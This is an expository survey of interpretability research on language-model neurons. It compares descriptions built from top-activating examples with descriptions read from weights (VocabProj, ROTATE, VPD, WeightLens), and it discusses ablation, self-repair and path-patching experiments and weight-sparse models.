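One person who replied to the post defends using activations. They argue that someone could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still know nothing about its safety without knowing what A and B are. The same weights might be safe on one set of inputs and unsafe on another.

The tiny language model supports a narrower version of this claim. Effectiveness and helpfulness are both averages over text, so neither can be read from the weights. The same virtual weight could be helpful in another collection of text where "utions" often followed "IN".

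But weights do have some meaning without the inputs. Each output of a language model corresponds to a token in its vocabulary, so the output weights of a neuron in the last layer show which tokens it favours relative to others, whatever text activates it. They don't show when the neuron activates or whether its effect matters. Even according to the reply, a model that works well carries a weak copy of its training data in its weights.

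The choice of inputs also determines which weights a researcher can safely ignore. A connection that does nothing on ordinary text might have an effect when the prompt is unusual. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think it likely that researchers can mostly ignore interference when studying a model's alignment, but they aren't fully convinced.

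### Looking for better units in the weights

If neurons mix features and activations alone can suggest the wrong units, another option is to look for units in the weights. Braun, Clive-Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this with adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. The method comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Unlike methods that train a new model with mostly zero weights, it works on an existing model. VPD splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, which the researchers call subcomponents:

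W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads from one direction, V, and writes to another, U. An MLP's output matrix can be split this way by neuron, so that each V picks out a single neuron and each U is that neuron's output weights. VPD can use other directions, so a subcomponent may involve many neurons.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1. If the importance is 0, removing all or part of the subcomponent should leave the model's output unchanged. Training favours subcomponents that are rarely important. It also tests the estimates by removing different amounts of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, chosen either at random or by a search for the most damaging combination.

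The combinations matter because subcomponents can cancel each other's effects. Suppose one adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would look unimportant in a test that only removed them together. Removing just one changes the logit by 5, so VPD has to count both as important.

### What the decomposition found

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and on average 205 were important at a given token. Giving VPD up to four times as much capacity did not increase the number in use, whereas transcoders tend to split their features further with more capacity.

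A subcomponent can respond strongly and still have little effect. For example, one subcomponent in the part of an attention layer that computes queries responds strongly to most verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only after words like "it" or "there". It matters in "there is" but not in "she is", because a query affects attention only if an earlier position has a matching key, and "she" doesn't provide one.

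The researchers also edited the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons and replaced its write direction with one that promotes the token "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This is good evidence that the write direction has the effect its weights suggest. However, the researchers call the example cherry-picked, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

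The decomposition is still only approximate. Keeping only the important subcomponents raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. A model trained with about a tenth of the computing power would reach a similar loss.

The importance estimates also failed under a search for damaging removals. After 20 steps, the outputs differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83 (zero would mean identical probabilities), and after 160 steps by 25.3. Braun and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible search, since a search can exploit interference in parts of the model that an input doesn't use. They have no firm answer on how much it should withstand.

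A small set of subcomponents can seem to explain more than it does for the same reason. For the prompt "The princess lost", six subcomponents were enough to raise the probability of "her" from 59% to about 90%. But when a search selected other subcomponents to leave partly in place, the probability fell below 0.05%. The six can produce the answer, but they don't explain how the full model keeps other answers from becoming more likely than "her".

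VPD therefore still needs data. Its subcomponents are made of weights, but the method uses text to find them and to estimate when they matter.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay also from Goodfire, Cammarata questions whether researchers need new units at all. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when he counts their positive and negative sides separately. The figure depends on how he treats weak activations and what he counts as one job.

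testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, responds to this work by recalling that researchers also want to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A neuron with one job on ordinary text could have another in such a situation, and an interference weight that never mattered before could be the cause.

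## Which method describes neurons better in direct comparisons?

Top-activating examples and weights each miss some of what a neuron does, so researchers have used both to describe the same neurons and tested the descriptions in the same way. Two studies did this for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Descriptions written from examples are better at predicting when a neuron fires, while those written from a vocabulary projection are modestly better at predicting how the neuron changes the model's text. A newer weight-based method also predicts when a neuron fires better than examples do, but the test partly favours the newer method.

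### Three sources for a description

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, had GPT-4o mini write descriptions from three kinds of evidence:

- MaxAct uses the texts that activate the neuron most.
- VocabProj uses the 50 tokens at each end of the neuron's vocabulary projection.
- TokenChange uses the 20 tokens at each end of a different list. The researchers fix the neuron's activation at a high value, run the model on 32 random prompts, and record how much each token's logit changes on average.

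TokenChange includes effects that pass through later layers, which VocabProj leaves out. Both need little computing power. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for all the MLP units in Gemma 2 2B, collecting examples from 3.2 million tokens takes about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and about 390 times as much as TokenChange.

The study also included the descriptions that Transluce published for Llama's neurons, which are the best-scoring of several candidates written from top examples.

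### An input test and an output test

For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the neuron and five unrelated ones. The researchers record the neuron's peak activation in each sentence, and the description passes if the average peak is higher for the first five. For example, if the first five sentences have peaks of 3.1, 2.8, 0.2, 4.0 and 1.9, and the others have 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the averages are 2.4 and 0.4, so the description passes. It would also pass with averages of 2.4 and 2.3, because the size of the gap doesn't matter.

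For the output test, the researchers fix the neuron's activation at four different values. At each value, the model continues three short openings, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens, which gives 12 texts. The researchers do the same with two random neurons. A language model then reads the description and picks which of the three sets it fits, so random guessing is right a third of the time.

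The results for 2,560 neurons, 80 from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were:

| Source of the description | Passed the input test | Passed the output test |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Transluce | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| VocabProj | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| All three kinds of evidence in one prompt | 86.2% | 41.8% |
| The three descriptions joined together | 84.9% | 44.6% |

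The margins of error are between 1 and 2 percentage points.

MaxAct scores 36.9% on the output test, less than 4 points above guessing, so a description written from top examples is almost no help in predicting how a neuron will change the model's text. VocabProj does better, but its descriptions still lead to the wrong set of texts more than half the time.

The input scores make neuron descriptions look better than they are. A neuron's average peaks on two sets of sentences are almost never exactly equal, so even a meaningless description should pass about half the time. An SAE feature, by contrast, often stays at zero in all ten sentences, which counts as a failure. This may partly explain why MaxAct passed the input test for only 30.3% of the residual-stream SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B.

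### What the output test can't detect

The output test checks the topic of a neuron's effect but not its direction. Two of the four fixed activations are positive and two are negative. A neuron that normally makes years less likely would make them more likely at a negative activation, so some of its 12 texts would contain many years. A judge given the description "years" could then pick the right set. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that, for simplicity, they didn't distinguish between promoting and suppressing a concept.

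The test also sets activations to values chosen for their effect on the output, so it measures what a neuron can do to the text. This may differ from what the neuron does at its normal activations.

To check the automated results, six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. They also preferred MaxAct for the inputs and VocabProj for the outputs, although VocabProj's lead was smaller than expected. The researchers suspect that people find it hard to notice a feature's subtle effects across many texts. They also note that MaxAct may have had an advantage on the inputs, because its descriptions came from the same examples the students saw.

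### Do combined descriptions do better?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that combining the three kinds of evidence gives the best descriptions. This was clearly true for residual-stream SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, where putting all the evidence in one prompt scored 66.6% on the input test and 64.9% on the output test. No single method scored above 57% on either test.

For neurons, none of the combinations in the study beat the Transluce descriptions on inputs or VocabProj on outputs. Joining the three descriptions came within 5 points of the best input score and within about 1 point of the best output score, so it is a reasonable choice when a single description has to cover both.

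VocabProj's lead on the output test isn't universal either. For residual-stream SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, MaxAct scored 71.8% and VocabProj scored 64.2%.

To see how the two kinds of description relate, the researchers compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions for 100 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, considering only descriptions that had passed both tests:

| Relation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
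| Similar | 41% | Both describe genres of storytelling, such as horror |
| Different parts of one role | 23% | Political events; days, weeks and months |
| The projection is more general | 23% | Bird species and wildlife; birdwatching and ornithology |
| No clear relation | 13% | Notable places and organisations; self-reflection and purpose |

All these descriptions had passed both tests, so bad descriptions probably don't fully explain the differences. In another of the study's examples, a feature activates on competitive business text and promotes "war". Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "bidding war" and "trade war", which neither would suggest alone.

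Weights can also help find inputs that a corpus lacks. The researchers took 1,850 SAE features that had never activated in the data on Neuronpedia and gave each up to about 1,600 prompts based on its VocabProj and TokenChange results. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features. In most successful cases, the start marker followed by a single token was enough. But the experiment did not compare these prompts with random tokens, so we don't know how much the projections contributed.

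### How ROTATE splits a neuron's weights

A plain vocabulary projection gives one list of tokens per weight vector, which may be too little for a neuron with several meanings. Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE to split the vector into several directions, which they call vocabulary channels. Each channel v should have a clearer vocabulary projection than the original weight vector w while staying fairly close to it. The search minimises this loss:

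loss = −λ × log(1 + kurtosis of W_U v) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the remaining terms penalise turning away from w. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Kurtosis here has 3 subtracted, so a normal distribution scores 0.

Made-up numbers for three candidate channels show the trade-off, with λ at 0.3 and the natural logarithm:

| Candidate | Kurtosis | Cosine with w | Loss |
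|---|---|---|---|
| w itself | 1 | 1.0 | −0.21 |
| A moderate turn | 50 | 0.6 | −0.78 |
| A large turn | 200 | 0.1 | −0.69 |

The moderate turn wins. The large turn has a much clearer projection, but it has little to do with the neuron.

To turn w without changing its length, ROTATE uses a Householder reflection, which mirrors a vector:

v = R w, where R = I − 2hhᵀ / |h|²

Here I is the identity matrix, and the vector h sets the angle of the mirror. If w = (1, 0) and h = (0.4, −0.8), then v = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length as w and a cosine of 0.6 with it. The search adjusts only h, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas a full matrix would have almost 17 million. A single reflection isn't strictly a rotation, but using two, which together make a rotation, gave almost the same results.

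The full procedure is:

1. Start with a random h.
2. Adjust h by gradient descent until the loss stops falling, and save the resulting v as a channel.
3. Find the tokens that v affects unusually strongly, meaning that their logit effects are more than a set number of standard deviations from the average.
4. Mask those tokens by counting their effects as zero from now on.
5. Repeat from step 1, for 50 channels in total.

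Masking is essential because without it, 20 runs on the same neuron mostly found the same direction again, and the channels together accounted for only 19% of the length of w, compared with 78% with masking. The researchers also mask "glitch tokens" from the start, because the model rarely saw these tokens in training and their extreme vectors would otherwise attract the search.

The results depend little on the random start. For 50 neurons in Gemma 2 2B, matching channels from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

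For 20 neurons in Gemma 2 2B, Avrahamy and colleagues checked where each channel's top 50 tokens rank in the plain projection of w. About 97% of these tokens were outside the projection's top 200, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. The researchers take this as evidence that ROTATE finds tokens that a plain projection misses. But a randomly chosen token would also be expected to rank near the middle of the list, so showing that these tokens matter to the neuron requires tests on the running model.

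### Do the channels match the neuron's behaviour?

The researchers ran such tests on 100 random neurons from each of four layers. For the input side, they split each neuron's gate weights, w_gate, into channels. A language model described each channel, and another prompt produced 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 that should not. The channel counted as faithful if the first set activated the neuron significantly more strongly. This is stricter than the test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, where any difference was enough.

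No existing method split single neurons in this way, so the researchers adapted SAE features for the purpose. They treated the 15 residual-stream features that aligned best with each neuron's weights as its channels. They tested these features using both Neuronpedia's descriptions and ones generated with ROTATE's own procedure.

| Model and layer | ROTATE | SAE features, Neuronpedia's descriptions | SAE features, ROTATE's procedure | Random baseline |
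|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

ROTATE's lead over the SAE features in the fourth column must come from the directions, because the same procedure produced both sets of descriptions. But the SAEs were not a strong baseline, since they were trained to reconstruct the residual stream rather than to split a neuron's weights. In Gemma, more than half of ROTATE's channels still failed the test.

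A second test measured how much of a neuron's behaviour the channels cover. The researchers sampled 100 of the 1,000 texts that activate each neuron most and matched each text to the channel v whose dot product with the residual stream was highest. A judge then had to pick that channel's description from a list that included four descriptions from other neurons. The judge was right 49% to 60% of the time for ROTATE and 36% to 49% for the SAE features, compared with 20% for guessing.

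Two simpler ways of splitting the weights did no better than chance in Gemma. One repeatedly takes the top 50 tokens of the plain projection as a channel and then masks them. It scored 0.10 for faithfulness, and the judge picked the right description 4% of the time. The other, FastICA, a standard algorithm that also looks for directions with high kurtosis, scored 0.25 and 18% on the same measures. Reading further down a token list is therefore not enough, although the sample was small, at 10 to 20 neurons per layer.

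### Removing one channel at a time

The researchers also removed channels from the weights. On the input side, they subtracted a channel v, scaled to length 1, from the gate weights:

new w = w − (w · v) v

Suppose a neuron's reading, w · x, is 2 for some text, and two channels each have a dot product of 0.8 with w. If the first channel has a dot product of 2.4 with x, removing it lowers the reading by 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92, to 0.08. If the second has a dot product of 0.1 with x, removing it lowers the reading by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, to 1.92.

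The experiment gave a similar result. Removing a text's matched channel brought the activation close to zero, while removing other channels left it nearly unchanged. This is partly because the researchers matched each text to the channel with the highest dot product, and removing that channel tends to subtract the most from the activation. The result still shows that the channels are fairly separate, but not that they carry distinct meanings or affect the model's output.

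On the output side, the researchers used Patchscopes, which has a model describe a vector in words. They wrote a prompt in which a few words each appeared twice, such as "cat" followed by "cat", and inserted the neuron's output weights as the next item to repeat. Removing a channel from the weights reduced the share of that channel's tokens in the model's answers by 87% to 90% on average. Removing a different channel increased that share by 14% to 24%, with wide variation.

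This is good evidence that the output weights contain separable concepts, but it doesn't test the neuron in normal use. The researchers inserted the output weights before the first layer, after multiplying them by up to 400 because they are far shorter than a token's vector. In normal use, this neuron writes to the residual stream at layer 18 and at a much smaller scale.

The channels can separate functions of a gated neuron that a plain list of top tokens would mix together. Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B has two such functions, one for each sign of its activation. Its strongest positive activations are on comparison operators in code and on text about positive and negative signs. Its strongest negative activations are on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". On the input side, the channels include "negative" and "until". On the output side, a positive activation promotes "negative"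 and "positive", while a negative one promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait".

### ROTATE against descriptions from examples

For the final contest, Gemini 2.0 Flash combined the descriptions of 25 channels from w_gate and 25 from w_in into one description of at most 50 words. It did this separately for positive and negative activations. There were two opponents:

- Transluce's published descriptions.
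- A baseline description that Gemini wrote from 20 top-activating examples and the plain projections of w_gate and w_in.

The comparison used 150 random neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was given a text that activated the neuron and two descriptions, and picked the description that better explained the activation. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a win only if it picked the same description both times.

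ROTATE did best on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation in the Pile, where it beat the Transluce descriptions 63% to 69% of the time. On the top 100 texts, it nearly tied with the baseline that combines examples and projections. It also beat both of the other methods in most tests on FineWeb, even though those texts came from Transluce's held-out test set.

The A/B neuron in the second section would produce the same pattern, because a method that doesn't depend on activation strength adds more below the very top of the range. But even rank 500 is extreme in a corpus of millions of tokens, so the comparison doesn't cover the ordinary activations that make up most of a neuron's firings.

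### How fair was the contest?

ROTATE finds its channels without running the model on any text, but its descriptions of them do use text. For each channel, the explainer received the top 50 tokens and up to five top-activating examples. With 50 channels, that is up to 250 examples per neuron, compared with 20 for the baseline. ROTATE's lead may therefore come partly from the explainer having more varied examples. A baseline with 250 examples from across the activation range would help to test this, but the comparison didn't include one.

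The judge's instructions also favour descriptions that list many themes. Under these instructions, a description should win if "at least one of its themes" explains the text, and the judge should not penalise it for covering other themes. If each of ten unrelated themes had a 10% chance of fitting a given text, at least one would fit about 65% of the time.

One of ROTATE's wins looks like a case of this. The text was about "the Posh Dining Room" on a cruise ship. ROTATE's description listed the word "the" alongside workplace interactions, code overrides, resilience, authentication, geographical locations, physical actions and possibly female names. It beat Transluce's "proper nouns; context indicating inquiry or explanation". For another neuron, the text was about prose poems. ROTATE's description mentioned code, partial words, Slavic languages and coupons, and it lost to Transluce's "references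 to poetic forms, styles, or innovation".

The judge in the contest never saw texts that don't activate the neuron, so descriptions weren't penalized for being too broad. In the strict audit by Huang and colleagues, a broad description would count as an error whenever the neuron failed to respond to one of the listed themes.

Using a language model as the judge is less of a concern. Three graduate students judged 50 of the same comparisons without knowing which method had produced each description, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This shows that the model follows the instructions much as people would, but not that the instructions are fair.

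The choice of baseline also matters, and the one the researchers used may not have been the strongest for negative activations. In a preliminary comparison of several versions on 20 neurons, the version with only examples won 61.8% of its comparisons for negative activations, while the version they chose, which adds the projections, won 47.1%. They chose it because it gives the explainer more evidence.

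The main layers, chosen for their alignment with the vocabulary, were also favourable to ROTATE. Avrahamy and colleagues tested other layers too, but without the SAE features for comparison:

| Model and layer | Faithful channels | Judge picked the right description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 2 | 46.9% | 40.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 8 | 45.2% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 42.9% | 37.4% |
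| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 4 | 49.7% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | 49.3% | 35.8% |

All of these are above chance, so the method isn't limited to the chosen layers. But the second column is well below the 49% to 60% in the main layers, and we don't know whether ROTATE would still beat the SAE features in these layers. The final comparison did include layer 12, which the researchers added to test an earlier layer.

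The most important limit for comparing examples with weights is that the final contest tests only what activates the neuron and doesn't use the output weights. ROTATE's win therefore shows that input weights can improve a description of when a neuron fires, but it provides no evidence about which method better describes what the neuron does when it fires. The best direct comparison for that is still the output test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, where VocabProj had a modest lead.

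ROTATE also looks only for directions that the vocabulary can express. The researchers acknowledge that this excludes entropy neurons and neurons that respond to a token's position.

### Weight-based descriptions of learned features

Two other studies use weights to interpret learned features rather than neurons, so their results may not carry over to neurons.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces WeightLens, a method for describing transcoder features. WeightLens first finds tokens whose vectors align unusually well with the feature's input direction. It then finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to the feature and adds the tokens that describe them. Finally, it runs each candidate token through the model on its own and keeps only those that activate the feature. WeightLens therefore uses activations as well as weights, but it needs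 no corpus.

A feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B shows why the last step matters. The feature responds to the word "all", but the tokens that align best with its input direction are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. The correct description can still be found from the weights, because the feature has a very strong connection to one in layer 18 that detects "all" directly.

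The check can also reject good candidates. A feature in layer 3 responds to Python code that draws plots, and an earlier feature that detects words such as "plots" has a strong connection to it. But "plots" alone doesn't activate the later feature, so WeightLens discards it.

WeightLens found tokens that passed the check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. For these features in Gemma, its descriptions were generally better than those from top examples at producing new sentences that activate the feature. Descriptions from examples did better on purity, which measures whether the feature activates only on what the description covers. Many features respond to particular contexts as well as to a token, and WeightLens misses the contexts. Descriptions from examples were also poor for features without a WeightLens description.

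The same researchers built CircuitLens for features that depend on context. It starts from activating texts but uses the model's weights and attention to identify the earlier tokens that caused the activation, and hides the rest from the explainer. It can also trace which of the following tokens the feature helped produce. One feature in layer 21 activates on "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". Top examples alone would show only what activates the feature. CircuitLens still depends on the corpus, and its best descriptions came from the larger of two datasets.

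In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used weights to measure how many SAE features have a readable projection. They counted a feature as readable if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and vectors and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, about a quarter of features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B had readable output projections. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to over half in the last. Input projections showed the opposite pattern, with many readable features in the first layers and almost none after the first third of the model. These figures depend on the cutoffs, but changing the cutoffs had little effect on the pattern across layers.

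They then tested whether the readable projections describe real effects. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they took the text that activated each feature most, removed the feature, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features of similar strength without a readable projection. They measured only the size of the change, and only on the most strongly activating text.

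For these features, a clear projection usually predicts an effect on the model's output. But Liu and Deng point out that earlier attempts to explain ordinary neurons by the tokens they predict generally failed to beat the baseline, and they think polysemantic neurons are a likely reason.

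## Which experiments can settle a conflict between the two accounts?

A method that describes neurons better on average can still be wrong about a particular neuron. When top-activating examples and weights suggest different descriptions of the same neuron, researchers need an experiment whose result depends on which description is right. Four kinds of experiment can help:

| Experiment | What the result shows | What it can miss |
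|---|---|---|
| Write new text that fits the description | Whether the neuron activates on what the description covers | Other text that activates the neuron, and everything the neuron writes |
| Remove the whole neuron | How the model's output changes without it | Effects that other components make up for |
| Remove the neuron's contribution to one component | Whether the neuron affects that component | Effects on all other components |
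| Remove a single weight | On which tokens that connection matters | How the connection works together with others |

Testing both labels for the toy "year" neuron from the first section takes two of these experiments. Running the model on new sentences such as "He was born in" would test "years", and removing the neuron would test "fewer years".

### Writing new text to fit a description

Researchers can generate images to fit a description, as well as sentences like those in the tests by Avrahamy and colleagues. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) gives the description to a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion and measures what share of the images strongly activate the neuron.

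Newly written inputs can expose a description that holds only in the corpus it was based on. For BERT's neuron 221, someone could write questions about what songs mean, but phrase them in the style of a novel. If these didn't activate the neuron, the description "meanings of songs" would be too broad. But if a model writes the inputs, its training data may make them all alike in some way that the description doesn't mention.

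This experiment can't find activating text that the description leaves out, which takes a separate search like the one in Huang and colleagues' audit.

### Removing a neuron when others can compensate

Whole-neuron ablation measures the effect on the output, but a small effect doesn't prove that the neuron was unimportant. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared how much an attention head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how much the logit changes when they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text:

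self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Researchers found this effect, called self-repair, in several families of models. It varied a lot from token to token and sometimes overcorrected, so that removing a head improved the prediction.

Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. With S as the scale before the removal and S′ as the scale after it:

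change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 10, S/S′ is 1.02, and the direct effect falls by 0.5. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale masks almost 40% of the head's direct effect.

Other components can also compensate for a removed one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer, another attention layer had a larger effect. In the extreme case, several components each carry enough information to produce the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that removing any one of them may then change nothing, although copying any one of them into a different run would change that run's answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups by removing the main components and then testing which of the others have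 become important.

### How much does an ablation remove?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backups were already opposing the removed component before its removal, rather than switching on in response to the damage. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

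The researchers changed the core neurons' activations in steps and measured how much each later unit, such as another neuron, contributed to the correct verdict. Most of these units followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

λ is 1 when the core neuron has its normal activation, −1 when it has its activation from the opposite version of the statement, and 0 halfway between. Suppose a unit has own = 1 and γ = −2. In the intact model it contributes −1, so it opposes the verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes 1. The unit follows the same rule in both cases, but someone who saw only the ablation would think that a backup had switched on. Of 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

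This experiment also tested labels derived from weights. The researchers had chosen the units because their vocabulary projections contained words about truth or falsity, but some units had no effect on the verdict and others opposed it. For example, the output weights of one neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3 8B lower the logits of "lie" and "lying". Its contribution to the verdict was −0.10 in the intact model and rose to +0.25 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core signal. The projection correctly shows which words the neuron affects, but not its role in the task.

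The same scale shows why zero ablation can mislead. Setting the core neuron's activation to v gives:

λ = 2 × (m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two versions of the statement, and Δ is its activation on the opposite version minus its activation on the current one. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true version and 2 on the false one, so m is 4. On the true version, setting the activation to 0 gives λ = 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2, which signals "false" more strongly than the false version does. On the false version, it gives λ = 2, which strengthens the correct signal. Setting the activation to 0 doesn't remove the signal in either case. Mean ablation brings λ closer to 0 on average, but it can overshoot when the two activations are close together.

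The study covers only one task, with the answer read at a single token, so we don't know how common such counterweights are elsewhere.

### Unnatural internal states

Like zero ablation, other interventions can create states that no text produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose two neurons' activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). If we take the first activation from the state (1, 0) and the second from the state (0, 1), we get (1, 1). Each activation is normal by itself, but the combination never occurs without intervention because it is 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle.

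This matters if a later part of the model responds to the combination. Suppose a later neuron activates only when the two activations add up to more than 1.5. Inside the circle, their sum never exceeds 1.41, so the later neuron never activates on real text. At (1, 1), the sum is 2 and it activates. A researcher might then credit the first two neurons with an effect they never have in normal use.

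Unnatural states can also be harmless, for instance when they differ from natural ones only in directions that the next weights map to zero. Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention produce unnatural states, but stress that this doesn't make conclusions from those methods wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that interactions between the changed part and the rest of the model grow with the size of the change. A result that holds for small changes and for several ways of replacing the activation is therefore more convincing than one from zero ablation alone.

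### Removing one path

When researchers know a neuron's total effect but not the path it takes through the model, they can use a path ablation, like the one that tested how L4.3594 affects an attention head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) describes the method as giving each component that reads from the neuron its own copy of the neuron's output and changing just one copy.

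This can separate two cases that look the same in a whole-neuron ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls them mediation and calibration. The numbers below are made up:

| | Mediation | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A's direct effect on the "year" logit | 0 | +1 |
| Effect of a later neuron B that reads from A | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Change in the logit after removing A entirely | −0.6 | −0.6 |
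| Change after removing only A's direct path to the logits | 0 | −1 |

Projecting A onto the vocabulary would correctly describe the direct path in both cases, but in the mediation case it would suggest that A has no effect on "year". The path experiment shows whether the projection describes the path that matters. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) used this method to check the vocabulary projections of three neurons that help GPT-2 predict years. The two methods' results differed only in size.

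Researchers partly choose what counts as one path. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) held all the other attention heads at their normal values but let the MLP layers change, so its "direct" effects include effects that pass through later MLP layers. A path experiment also covers only the path the researcher thought to test.

### Removing one weight

In an ordinary model, most single weights have almost no measurable effect. Apple's *The super weight* describes a handful of exceptions, weights whose removal can destroy a model's ability to write coherent text. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed such weights in OLMo, but found that removing the largest weights in Gemma 2 9B was harmless. A weight that every prediction depends on reveals little about what any particular neuron means.

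Single-weight experiments are more informative in models with few nonzero weights. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained such models to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer and fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to just a few dimensions of the residual stream.

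The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could do a simple task when everything else was replaced with its average activation. Across 20 tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string, uses two MLP neurons, one attention head and nine connections in total.

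Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested. Its weights showed that the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the full model did fail on long nested lists. This is good evidence for their reading of the weights, because they used it to predict a mistake that the full model makes.

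The circuits themselves are weaker evidence. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) trained similar models on simple stories and looked for a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. About 30 units were enough for more than 95% accuracy, although making these predictions would not have helped the original model in training. Some units also played a different role in the circuit than in the full model. Drori mostly used zero ablation and thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits.

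These problems arise when researchers remove most of a model and search for whatever combination still works. Removing one weight from an otherwise intact model largely avoids them.

### Conditional ablation

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description can capture when a single weight matters. For each nonzero weight in a sample from the MLP layers, they used this procedure:

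1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's prediction changes at each token.
2. Collect the tokens that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side.
3. Have a language model write 100 candidate descriptions of these places, each as a short Python function that returns true or false for any token.
4. Score each candidate by switching the weight on only where the function returns true, and keep the best one.

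The score compares the model's average loss, or cross-entropy (CE), under four conditions. CE_0 is the loss of the intact model, and CE_∅ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. CE_f is the loss with the weight switched on only where description f is true, and CE_¬f is the loss with it switched on only where f is false. The formulas are:

ΔCE = CE_∅ − CE_0

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE_0) / ΔCE

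inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE_0) / ΔCE

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

A good description has high recovery, because switching the weight on in the described places restores the model's performance. It also has a low inverse, because switching the weight on everywhere else doesn't help.

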